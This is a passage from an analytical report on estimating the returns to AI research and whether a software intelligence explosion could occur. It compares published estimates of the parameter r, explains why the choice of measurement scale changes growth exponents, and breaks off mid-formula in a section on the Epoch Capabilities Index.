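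Later that year, Anson Ho (one of the 2024 authors) and Parker Whitfill published estimates for language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They used the same Bayesian method and measured research input by the number of papers in each field. The median r was 1.89 for language models (90% interval 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09). The earlier study, which counted authors instead of papers, estimated 1.44 for vision.

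Taken alone, the figure for language models is the strongest published evidence for an r above 1 in the kind of software that matters most here. But papers are a poor measure of the research done inside an AI company, so Ho and Whitfill also estimated r using a different measure of research input. They combined staff and computing power at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, from late 2022 onwards, and divided one growth rate by the other.

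They express growth in natural logarithms, so a rate of 1.1 a year means that a quantity is multiplied by e^1.1, or about 3, every year. Their inputs were:

- 1.1 for the efficiency of training language models;
- 1.3 for OpenAI's spending on computing power, which is a 3.7-fold increase each year;
- 0.85 for its staff, a 2.3-fold increase;
- a weight of 0.67 for computing power, which leaves 0.33 for staff.

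The weight is the elasticity of research input with respect to computing power. In a competitive market, it should equal the share of the research budget that goes on computing power. OpenAI's budget for 2024 had about $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries, a share of 59%. A fuller calculation that included employees' shares in the company gave about 75%, and Ho and Whitfill took the middle. Research input therefore grew at

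0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

a year, and

r = 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96

Changing the weight makes little difference. A weight of 59% gives an r of 0.99, and 75% gives 0.93. Leaving out computing power matters much more, raising r to 1.29 (1.1 divided by 0.85). Whether this estimate is above or below 1 therefore depends on whether computing power counts as a research input. Even the 0.96 describes a period when staff and chips were both increasing quickly, and the feedback would be weaker if the stock of chips were fixed.

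Tadepalli's own estimate, from October 2026, uses laboratory staff alone as the research input. The logarithm of staff numbers at OpenAI and other leading laboratories had been growing by about 0.86 a year. For efficiency, Tadepalli relies mainly on the computing power needed to run a model, which is the quantity that matters for the feedback loop. The most direct evidence is the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. With the effect of cheaper hardware removed, the fall in price implies efficiency growth of 1.17 a year. That figure comes from a small number of models over a short period, so Tadepalli gives it half the weight and divides the rest equally among three estimates of growth in training efficiency (0.99, 0.92 and 0.09). The weighted average is 0.92, and dividing it by 0.86 gives an r of 1.07.

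Each doubling of research effort would then make AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to keep the pace constant. To express the uncertainty, Tadepalli drew the two growth rates at random 200,000 times. The 95% interval for r was 0.45 to 2.52, and r exceeded 1 in 56% of the draws. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires both an r above 1 and AI taking over new research tasks fast enough. Most of the spread comes from the efficiency figures. The price data alone would have given an r of 1.36, while the lowest of the four estimates, which leaves out improvements that grow more valuable as models get larger, would have given about 0.1.

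### The estimates side by side

| Source | Field | Research input | Output | r | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | US economy | Research spending divided by wages | Total factor productivity | 0.32 | – |
| Erdil and colleagues | US economy | As above | As above | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | Test runs per day | Efficiency at a fixed strength of play | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) |
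| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | Authors | Training efficiency | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 (90%) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Authors | Amount of experience needed to learn | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 (90%) |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers | Authors | Solving efficiency | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 (90%) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | Authors | Solving efficiency | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 (90%) |
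| Eth and Davidson | Algorithms of all kinds | Programming jobs and degrees | Median gain in efficiency | about 4 | – |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software | Judgement from several fields | Efficiency and capability | – | 1–4 (best guess) |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software | Judgement, starting from computer vision | Efficiency and capability | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Papers | Training efficiency | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) |
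| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Papers | Training efficiency | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Staff and computing power at OpenAI | Training efficiency | 0.96 | – |
| Tadepalli | Frontier AI | Laboratory staff | Mainly the efficiency of running a model | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 (95%) |

The numbers in the r column use several definitions. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1, so their figure is 1/β. Erdil and colleagues define r as λ/β. Ho and Whitfill use the same definition, and in their second estimate they apply it to staff and computing power combined. Eth and Davidson count how many times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research, including gains in capability, and Davidson and Houlden follow them. Tadepalli counts doublings in the useful work that AI gets from a unit of computing power on tasks it can already do, so better work on the same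 task also counts as efficiency.

λ/β can differ a lot from the exponent given by the cumulative definition unless growth is steady. Suppose Stockfish's developers ran the same number of tests every day for decades. Crowding would stay constant, and each doubling of the cumulative number of tests would eventually produce 1/β doublings of efficiency, or 2.1 with the fitted parameters, but λ/β would still be 0.83. λ/β is the right exponent for the feedback loop because more efficient AI would add researchers who work at the same time and get in each other's way.

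All the central estimates for software are well above those for the US economy, and so are some for hardware. Eth and Davidson cite earlier work by Davidson that put r at about 7 for computing hardware and about 5 for graphics chips, though they suspect both figures are somewhat too high. The low value for the economy is still a warning that returns can be low in a broad, mature field. With λ at 1 and β at 3.1, a technology that did all its own research would have a growth exponent of −1.1, and each doubling would take more than four times as long as the last.

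The comparison with the economy is loose, because a doubling means something different in each case. US productivity grew by a factor of about 2.5 between 1948 and 2014. At one doubling every nine months, computer vision software improved by the same factor in one year.

The growth exponent, p = 1 + β(r − 1), also depends on β, which most of these data barely constrain. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues estimate a median β of 0.99, which gives a p of about 1.43 when r is 1.44. The 90% interval for β runs from 0.22 to 4.05. With the same r, p is 1.10 at the low end, where each doubling takes 7% less time than the one before, and 2.8 at the high end, where each takes about 70% less.

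## Why do the estimates differ so much, and would a past value still hold?

Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI imply that its research input roughly tripled every year after late 2022. At that pace, r is about 0.4 if software efficiency rises 1.5-fold a year, 1.0 if it triples and 2.1 if it rises tenfold. (Each value is the logarithm of efficiency's yearly growth factor divided by the logarithm of 3.) Researchers' estimates of software progress span about this range, so the choice of output measure can determine whether r is above or below 1.

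### How fast has software improved?

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, gives a widely used estimate near the middle of the range. Using more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023, they found that the computing power needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, so efficiency rose about 2.8-fold a year. Their 95% interval for the halving time was five to 14 months. If research input triples each year, that interval alone allows any r from 0.5 to 1.5.

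In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues tried to account for an estimated rise in efficiency of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. They removed well-known innovations from small models and measured how much efficiency fell. The innovations they tested explained less than a tenfold gain, and others from the literature brought the total to less than 100-fold. A 100-fold gain over 11 years is about 1.5-fold a year.

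Most of the missing gain depended on scale. Early in the period, language models often used LSTMs, networks that read text one piece at a time. Developers later switched to transformers, the design behind today's chatbots. The transformer's advantage grows with the computing power used in training, so an experiment on small models captures little of it. The estimate of 1.5 can therefore be right for small models, and the estimate of 3 for models near the frontier.

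*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reached a similar figure for small models using a different method. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text, and trained models on different combinations of the two. At their largest scale, 10^19 arithmetic operations, better data had raised efficiency 12-fold and better model designs 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. If research input tripled each year, r would be about 0.6.

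Patel and Han warn against reading too much into the low figure for model design. Much of that research made larger training runs possible by stopping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory, and a test at a fixed small scale does not measure this benefit. They also suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have capacity to spare.

Counting new capabilities as well as efficiency is one way to reach a figure of ten or more. Davidson and Houlden assume a three-month doubling time in their simulation, which is equivalent to a 16-fold gain each year. If research input triples each year, that would put r at 2.5.

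### Gains that need growing hardware

A software intelligence explosion by definition happens on a fixed stock of hardware, so an estimate of r for that case should exclude software gains that came only because laboratories kept buying chips.

Davidson's 2025 estimate of r started from the measured value of 1.4 for computer vision. Davidson doubled this to 2.8 because efficient training also produces more capable models, raised it to about 4 for improvements made after the main training run, and lowered it to 3 for slower growth in computing power for experiments. A large correction for the fixed scale of hardware then reduced it to about 1.7. A final reduction, for returns that diminish faster as software matures, gave the median of 1.2 that Davidson and Houlden used.

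Davidson lowered r from 3 to 1.7 by multiplying it by 9/16, the ratio of two estimates of how long efficiency in image recognition takes to double. Epoch AI had found that it doubled every nine months. OpenAI had found a doubling time of 16 months by measuring how much computing power a program needed to reach one fixed level of performance. Reaching that level takes less computing power as software improves, so OpenAI's measurement leaves out techniques that help only at larger scales.

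This step accounts for more of the difference between 3 and 1.2 than anything else. If Davidson had skipped it and made the last reduction in proportion, the median would have been about 2.1.

Davidson (November 2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that scale matters less than this suggests, and gives an example with made-up numbers. Mixture of experts, a design in which each piece of text activates only part of the network, might improve efficiency 1.1-fold in a training run of 10^20 operations and fourfold in a run of 10^25. Suppose a company adopts the design at the smaller scale. If it measures the benefit straight away, it records a 1.1-fold gain. If it compares the old and new designs years later at the larger scale, it records a fourfold gain, although most of that appeared only because the company had bought more chips.

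Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, when the scale of training has barely changed. If so, their figures contain little of this inflation, and the correction to r is small. But the guess covers only companies' internal records, and most published values of r use public estimates that compare models built a decade apart. Frequent measurement also doesn't remove another effect, which Davidson mentioned in 2025. When hardware grows, researchers can work at a scale that nobody has tried before, where easy improvements remain. On a fixed stock of chips, those improvements would run out. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the data that would settle the matter.

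### What counts as research?

The denominator of the ratio is no easier to measure than the numerator. Ho and Whitfill's two estimates for language models, 1.89 and 0.96, use almost the same efficiency growth and differ mainly in what they count as research input.

A count of papers on language includes work that never influenced a leading model and misses work from other fields that did. Transformers, for example, use residual connections, shortcuts that carry information past a layer of the network, which came largely from computer vision. Counting vision papers as well would add much irrelevant work. A paper count also misses the people at AI companies who train models and publish nothing.

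Counting only a company's own staff and chips solves the last problem but leaves out what the company learned from universities. Ho and Whitfill think this makes the estimate of r too low, because academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies. Suppose OpenAI's research input grew by 1.15 log units a year, as they estimate, while academic input grew by 0.4 and contributed equally. Total input would then have grown by about 0.78 a year, and r would be 1.4 instead of 0.96. Ho and Whitfill also suggest that many academic ideas fail at the scale of a frontier model, which would make the correction smaller. They could not calculate the correction because nobody has good records of how much computing power universities used.

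The Jones model also omits data as an input, yet in Patel and Han's experiment data produced more than three times as much gain as model design. Their 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Later collections drew on the whole web, and their makers trained classifiers to pick out the most useful text. Developers can switch to the whole web only once, so if much of the gain came from that step, the measured growth in efficiency overstates what further research would bring. But AI researchers could do filtering well, because they can train small models on different selections and see which does best.

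METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure research input directly, in hours of work. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, it studied a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. In 82 recorded steps, they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold improvement. Interviews with two leading contributors and estimates from an AI model both suggested about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed. At that rate, the whole improvement took roughly 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of work for one person. METR considers the figure very uncertain. It is also an average, so estimating how quickly improvements get harder to find would require knowing how much more work the last steps took than the first.

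### Why the data cannot separate crowding from difficulty

Even perfect counts would not be enough to estimate λ and β separately, because research input and efficiency have both grown fairly steadily, and steady growth determines only the ratio λ/β. If input and efficiency both triple every year, for example, the records would be the same whether λ and β are both 1 or both 0.2. This is why some of Ho and Whitfill's fits gave a λ above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. They call that unrealistic and trust only the ratio.

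If research input suddenly grew tenfold, progress would be ten times as fast if λ is 1, but only 1.6 times as fast if λ is 0.2. Automating AI research would cause such a jump, so the data are least useful for predicting its effects, which are what forecasters most want to know.

### The acceleration of 2026

Dividing one growth rate by another gives r only when growth is steady, and evidence from late 2026 suggests that it has not been. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published log-perplexity scores for the company's models back to GPT-3.5. The scores are for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities a model gave to the tokens that actually came next, so lower is better. OpenAI tests its models on its own computer code, which it keeps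 out of the training data.

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, which scored about 0.76, began to solve major open problems in mathematics. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the later model.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the scores, with a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 per year before the break and by 0.156 per year after it, about seven times as fast.

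An estimate of r from these data would depend almost entirely on the dates chosen. If, very roughly, efficiency growth followed the slope of the line while research input kept growing as before, an r of 0.5 in the earlier period would become 3.5 in the later one. Neither value would measure λ/β, because growth was not steady across the break.

Under the Jones model, the change is also hard to explain by ordinary growth in research. For progress to become seven times as fast at a given level of technology, research input must rise sevenfold if λ is 1 and 49-fold if λ is 0.5. At the rates that Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI, this would take 1.7 and 3.4 years respectively, but the change happened within months.

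AI itself may have supplied the extra research. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only in small part to automation, though it adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gives a more detailed version of OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, people made the improvements gradually, and the company then applied them all at once, along with a backlog of unused computing power.

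The timing of the flat stretch fits this account. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If gw is right, someone estimating r should average progress over the whole period, because research in 2024 and 2025 produced the results of 2026. They would still have to separate the effect of better software from that of larger training runs, since both lower the score.

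Some of the change may not be real. Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI's test set is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so scores before and after such a change are not directly comparable. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the acceleration. Nobody knows the lowest score that any model could reach, and without that number we cannot reliably convert a fall in log-perplexity into a gain in efficiency.

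OpenAI's scores also leave out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as writing code. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the equivalent curve for Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer, and warned about this omission. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3. All three had a log-perplexity of about 0.90, but their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose from 127 to 142.5 to 149. Using pretraining scores as the output would therefore suggest that research in that period achieved almost nothing and put r close to zero, while the index would show rapid progress.

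Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had assumed. Analysts usually estimate software progress by subtracting the contribution of computing power from the total gain. If they overestimated the computing power, they underestimated software progress, and r should be higher.

### Did AI speed up its own development?

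METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, and 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarizes the results (RSI is short for recursive self-improvement). METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Its best guess was that Anthropic's own AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, and it ruled out additional computing power as the main cause. The public version of the study omits most of the reasoning behind the 80%, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

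If METR is right, staff numbers are no longer a good measure of research input at Anthropic. Tadepalli's method divides by the growth of staff, so if progress doubled in speed while staff kept growing at the same rate, the method would give twice the earlier r. This would happen even if ideas were getting harder to find exactly as before, because the method would count part of the AI's contribution as higher returns to human work.

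In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong page begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a competing explanation for why Anthropic's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index doubled in speed in late 2025. OpenAI's progress had also doubled in speed once, in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Nobody credited that speedup to AI agents, which were then too weak to help much. Perhaps the same training method reached Anthropic a year later.

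Other data give this some support. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds an acceleration at about the time reasoning models arrived, but not on every measure. On WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, a single straight line fits the whole record best. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on this kind of work. A general rise in research productivity should arguably have accelerated progress on this test too.

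Both explanations are compatible with r above or below 1. According to nostalgebraist, progress at each company has followed a roughly straight line since its break, although the data are sparse. A one-time doubling in speed could come from a new training method or a new set of AI assistants. Self-sustaining acceleration would require the line to keep getting steeper while staff and chips stayed fixed, but they have not stayed fixed at any company.

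### When a good fit fails

A formula can fit a long record very well and still fail soon afterwards. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in the journal *Science*. They fitted a curve to estimates of the world's population over about two thousand years:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. The curve solves the power law dN/dt = kN^p with p close to 2, the value that Kremer's population study later suggested. It becomes infinite on the date in the title, which has now passed with a little over 8 billion people alive.

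The curve was still close to the actual population thirty years after publication. It gives 5.0 billion for 1990, when the population was about 5.3 billion. For 2020 it gives almost 27 billion, against an actual 7.8 billion. The problem would have been visible far sooner in the growth rate, which on the curve rises from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 2.7% in 1990. The actual rate peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and then fell.

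The curve reflected a feedback loop in which more people produced more technology and more technology supported more people. Technology kept improving after 1960, but people who became richer and better educated, and who could get contraception, chose to have fewer children. Better technology no longer led to faster population growth, and earlier data could not have shown when that would happen. The corresponding link in the AI loop is the assumption that better software leads to more research, and the data used to estimate r do not cover that link either.

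In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a statistical relationship may break down when a government bases policy on it, because people change their behaviour in response. In the standard example, unemployment had for years tended to be low when inflation was high, but when governments accepted more inflation in the 1970s, unemployment rose anyway.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who writes about the risks of advanced AI, brought this Lucas critique into the debate about machine intelligence. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he argues for studying the causes of growth instead of extending historical trends. Agriculture, science and computers made people more productive, but nobody could use the gains to enlarge human brains or speed up neurons. An AI could make equivalent improvements to itself. The historical record therefore covers a period when the researchers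 themselves stayed the same, and Yudkowsky expects much faster growth once they can change.

Yudkowsky illustrates the danger of extrapolation with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The growth was slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons appeared only after a delay. If each neutron had led to 1.0006 immediate ones, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Someone who only watched the instruments and kept adding uranium would have had no warning of this faster growth. Fermi knew how the atoms behaved and stayed in the safe range.

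The economist Robin Hanson gives more weight to the record. As Yudkowsky describes Hanson's position, the world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, although it is full of intelligent people who reinvest what they discover. Hanson sees no obvious reason why replacing some of them with machines would change this pattern, and any one AI would be small beside billions of people. Yudkowsky notes that Hanson had not confirmed this summary. Hanson still predicts that growth could become much faster, with the world economy doubling in between a month and a year, based on earlier jumps in the growth rate such as those that came with farming and industry.

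An advantage of Hanson's approach is that a long record includes the effects of causes nobody has thought of, whereas a theory built from causes can omit an important one without its author noticing. But Yudkowsky's objection applies especially strongly to r, because r depends on λ, which describes how human researchers get in each other's way. A thousand copies of one AI might duplicate each other's work more than people do, because they tend to have the same ideas, or less, because they can share results instantly. The Lucas critique is therefore a reason to distrust the old value of r, but we can't infer from it whether the new value would be higher or lower.

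### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill conclude that researchers have already learned most of what they can from the existing data, and they propose experiments instead. They add that the Jones model came from an economy whose inputs grew by a few per cent a year, while automation might raise research input by several factors of ten.

One experiment would measure how much software progress comes from better data, by varying the data and the algorithms separately. Patel and Han's study does this at small scale. In a second experiment, an organisation would assign computing budgets to researchers at random and count the useful innovations each group found. Staff and chips have grown together in the past, and random assignment would break that link and show how much researchers can achieve when chips are scarce. Other experiments would test whether algorithms discovered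 in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, a laboratory could make progress with small experiments.

None of these would measure β directly. A random allocation lasting a few months could show how progress responds to more people or chips, but measuring how quickly research gets harder requires observing a long stretch of progress.

Ho and Whitfill themselves doubt that experiments will settle the question. Researchers could still interpret the results with a faulty model, and only a few companies have enough computing power to test an algorithm at the scale of a frontier model. One reader of their proposal questioned the whole approach and suggested studying what stops AI from doing research tasks now, such as its need for many examples or its difficulty with unfamiliar problems.

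## Does the answer depend on how intelligence is measured?

OpenAI's progress from GPT-4o to o3 looks like stagnation on pretraining scores but like rapid progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Choosing between the two measures means answering whether AI systems can be ranked from less to more intelligent on a single line and, if so, whether the gaps between them have a size. The finishing order of a race, for example, shows who was fastest but not by how much. Ord remarks in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that researchers widely recognise the problem with ranking but mostly overlook the problem with gaps.

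### Putting AI systems in order

Researchers don't agree on what intelligence is. The AI researcher François Chollet defines it as the ability to learn many skills efficiently, so a system's intelligence is its capability relative to the data and computing power it needed. A model that passes tests because its developers trained it on most of the public internet could rank high on capability but low on Chollet's definition. Measuring capability alone still requires deciding how much weight to give each skill, such as programming, medicine or chess.

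Most tests put AI models in roughly the same order. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind the ECI in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They fitted a single capability score to each of 179 models, using 1,324 results from 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, these scores accounted for 81% of the variation on average. Some of the errors followed a pattern, with Anthropic's Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Greg Burnham analysed nearly the same data and found a second dimension of skill, which he named "Claudiness". Models that score high on it are good at coding but poor at vision and mathematics.

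*Messier* (2026) compares the ECI with a ranking from a separate collection of benchmark results. The rank correlation across 74 models was 0.84, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. The order of models with widely different scores therefore seems fairly reliable, at least as a ranking of benchmark performance.

### Why a growth exponent needs a true zero

A ranking doesn't show how far apart its items are, so nobody can calculate a growth exponent from it. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies to AI an old classification of scales, which sorts them by how much one can change the numbers without changing what they mean.

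| Scale | Changes that preserve its meaning | Examples | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Anything that keeps the order | A ranking of models | "Better than" |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Degrees Celsius, the ECI | Comparing gaps |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length, software efficiency | Percentages and doublings |

The growth exponent p compares percentages, which make sense only on a scale with a true zero, and the ECI has none. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 because those numbers were convenient. In the original units of Ho and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024 version) scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65.

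Suppose progress doubled in speed while the best models advanced from Sonnet's level to GPT-5's. In the original units, the level rose by 46%, so p is log 2 / log 1.46, or about 1.8. For the same models and the same doubling in speed, the level on the published index rose by 15%, which gives a p of 4.8.

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) deals with this by prescribing one canonical scale and converting all scores to it before any calculation. This would make results comparable, but a different choice of scale would have produced a different exponent.

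Chess has a natural ratio scale in the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a strength, defined so that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. The more familiar Elo ratings are the logarithm of this strength, scaled so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A program that gains 50 Elo points every year is therefore improving linearly in Elo, while its strength grows exponentially, by 33% a year. Ord complains that papers contrast chess with other fields because chess programs improve "only" linearly, when the same record could equally be called exponential.

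### What rescaling does to the exponent

Suppose that A obeys the power law dA/dt = kA^p, and that somebody else measures the same systems by B = A^m, where m is a positive number. By the chain rule,

dB/dt = mA^(m−1) × kA^p = mkA^(m+p−1)

Since A = B^(1/m), this becomes

dB/dt = mkB^q, where q − 1 = (p − 1)/m

Suppose a measure of intelligence A grows at a rate proportional to A^p, and a second measure B equals A^m, where m is positive. B also follows a power law, but its exponent is 1 + (p − 1)/m. If p is 1.2, the exponent is 1.4 when B is the square root of A and 1.1 when B is the square of A. Other values of m can turn 1.2 into 1.01 or 3, but not into 1 or less, because dividing p − 1 by a positive number doesn't change its sign. B's percentage growth rate is always m times A's, so the two rates rise and fall together, and any singularity comes on the same date.

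In the chess program Stockfish, for example, doubling efficiency adds 99 Elo points, which multiplies strength by 1.77, so strength grows as efficiency to the power 0.82. If Stockfish did all its own research, its growth exponent would be 0.90 measured by strength, compared with 0.92 measured by efficiency.

A logarithm changes the equation more deeply. If B = log A (using natural logarithms), then

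dB/dt = (1/A) × dA/dt = kA^(p−1) = ke^((p−1)B)

When p is 1, the right-hand side is k, so exponential growth in A becomes linear growth in log A, and the exponent falls from 1 to 0. For any other p, the equation for log A is not a power law. The self-improving Stockfish would follow an equation of this kind on the Elo scale, with its rate of progress halving for about every 1,200 points gained.

Somebody could still fit a power law to B over a short stretch, but the exponent would change as B grew. A 1% rise in B raises the speed by (p−1)B per cent, so the local exponent is (p−1)B. If p is 1.1, the local exponent stays below 1 until B reaches 10, by which time A is 22,000. With k and A₀ both equal to 1, the singularity comes at time 10. Until time 6.3, the growth rate of A rises while the growth rate of log A falls. Researchers could therefore correctly report either acceleration or slowdown,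 depending on which scale they used, so a fitted exponent has no meaning unless we know its scale.

### Which singularities are real?

In that example, A and log A both become infinite at time 10. Ord calls two measures similar if each grows without bound whenever the other does, and shows that if one has a finite-time singularity, the other has one at the same time. A general test for singularities, which Ord calls the blow-up condition, also gives the same result for both. A measure and its logarithm are similar, so researchers can use either one to look for a singularity.

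The result is of limited use for interpreting data because it concerns what happens as A approaches infinity, and all data come from well before that. A finite record might show that growth is faster than exponential, but Ord notes that this property does depend on the scale. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also warns that returns measured over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity unless one already knows the form of the equation.

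Some pairs of measures are not similar in Ord's sense. An AI that answers 90% of questions correctly makes one error in every 10 questions. At 99% it makes one in every 100, and at 99.9% one in every 1,000. Suppose that reliability rises in a straight line from zero and reaches 100% at time t\*. The average number of questions per error is then

M = 1 / (1 − t/t\*)

which solves dM/dt = M²/t\*, a power law with an exponent of 2. Measured by M, the system goes through a singularity at t\*. Measured by reliability, it gains the same number of percentage points each month and then starts getting everything right.

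Ord uses an example from engineering, the time between failures, and compares it to what physicists call a coordinate singularity, an infinity that comes from how something is measured. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained one at the hole's outer edge. Physicists took decades to establish that nothing becomes infinite there.

Ord suspects that software efficiency and intelligence may also differ. Unlimited efficiency would solve many problems, but recent progress has relied heavily on training models on tasks whose answers a computer can check. On other tasks, performance might level off however much computing power is available. If so, even a completed singularity in efficiency would not produce a system that outperforms people at everything.

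### What the time horizon and the ECI measure

The best-known measure of AI progress, the 50% time horizon, resembles the time between failures. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed human experts on a set of mostly software tasks and then gave the tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long the experts take on tasks that the model completes half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The horizon measures how long the tasks take people, and the AI may be much faster. METR (2026) corrected the common misreading that it is how long an AI can work on its own.

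Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) relates time horizons to failure rates. If an AI has a fixed chance of failing in each minute of a task, its success rate halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount, which is the 50% time horizon. Halving the failure rate doubles the horizon, and a failure rate of zero makes it infinite. An infinite horizon would therefore mean perfect reliability on one family of tasks. The system might still be unable to learn on the job or to have original ideas, and another system might solve much harder problems of the same kind. METR would run out of tasks long before a system reached an infinite horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the current set of tasks.

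The exponential growth of the horizon also has a lot to do with its definition. METR fits a curve in which the odds of success depend on the logarithm of task length:

log(odds of success) = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the human time, α is the model's ability, and β (unrelated to the difficulty parameter) determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At a success rate of 50% the left-hand side is zero, so log₂(t) = α/β and the horizon is 2^(α/β). If β is the same for every model, the horizon grows exponentially as ability rises by equal steps.

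Ho and colleagues found nearly the same relationship between the horizon and their capability score, C:

time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

This formula accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The best models' scores rose roughly linearly, by about 0.55 a year, which the formula converts into a horizon that grows 7.6-fold a year. A fitted power law would have an exponent of about 0 for the score and about 1 for the horizon.

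*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay, treats the two famous charts as the same chart with a transformed vertical axis. If each extra hour of time horizon counted equally, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress in AI before Opus 4.5. Hardly anyone would accept that, which is a reason to compare time horizons by their ratios instead.

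Equal multiples of a time horizon can also represent different gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. The relationship is nearly linear over most of the range, but between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model in the two-to-30-minute range can triple its horizon with little extra ability, so an exponent fitted there would indicate an acceleration that mostly reflects the choice of tasks.

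When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's ability directly and converted the units, the points fell almost exactly on METR's published estimates. METR's chart, which has a logarithmic axis, therefore seems to show ability well and time horizons slightly less well. Difficulty may not keep rising steadily for tasks longer than those METR has.

The ECI might look like the safer choice because it measures ability without converting it into hours. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That equality comes from an assumption about how scores respond to capability:

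score = σ(α(C − D))

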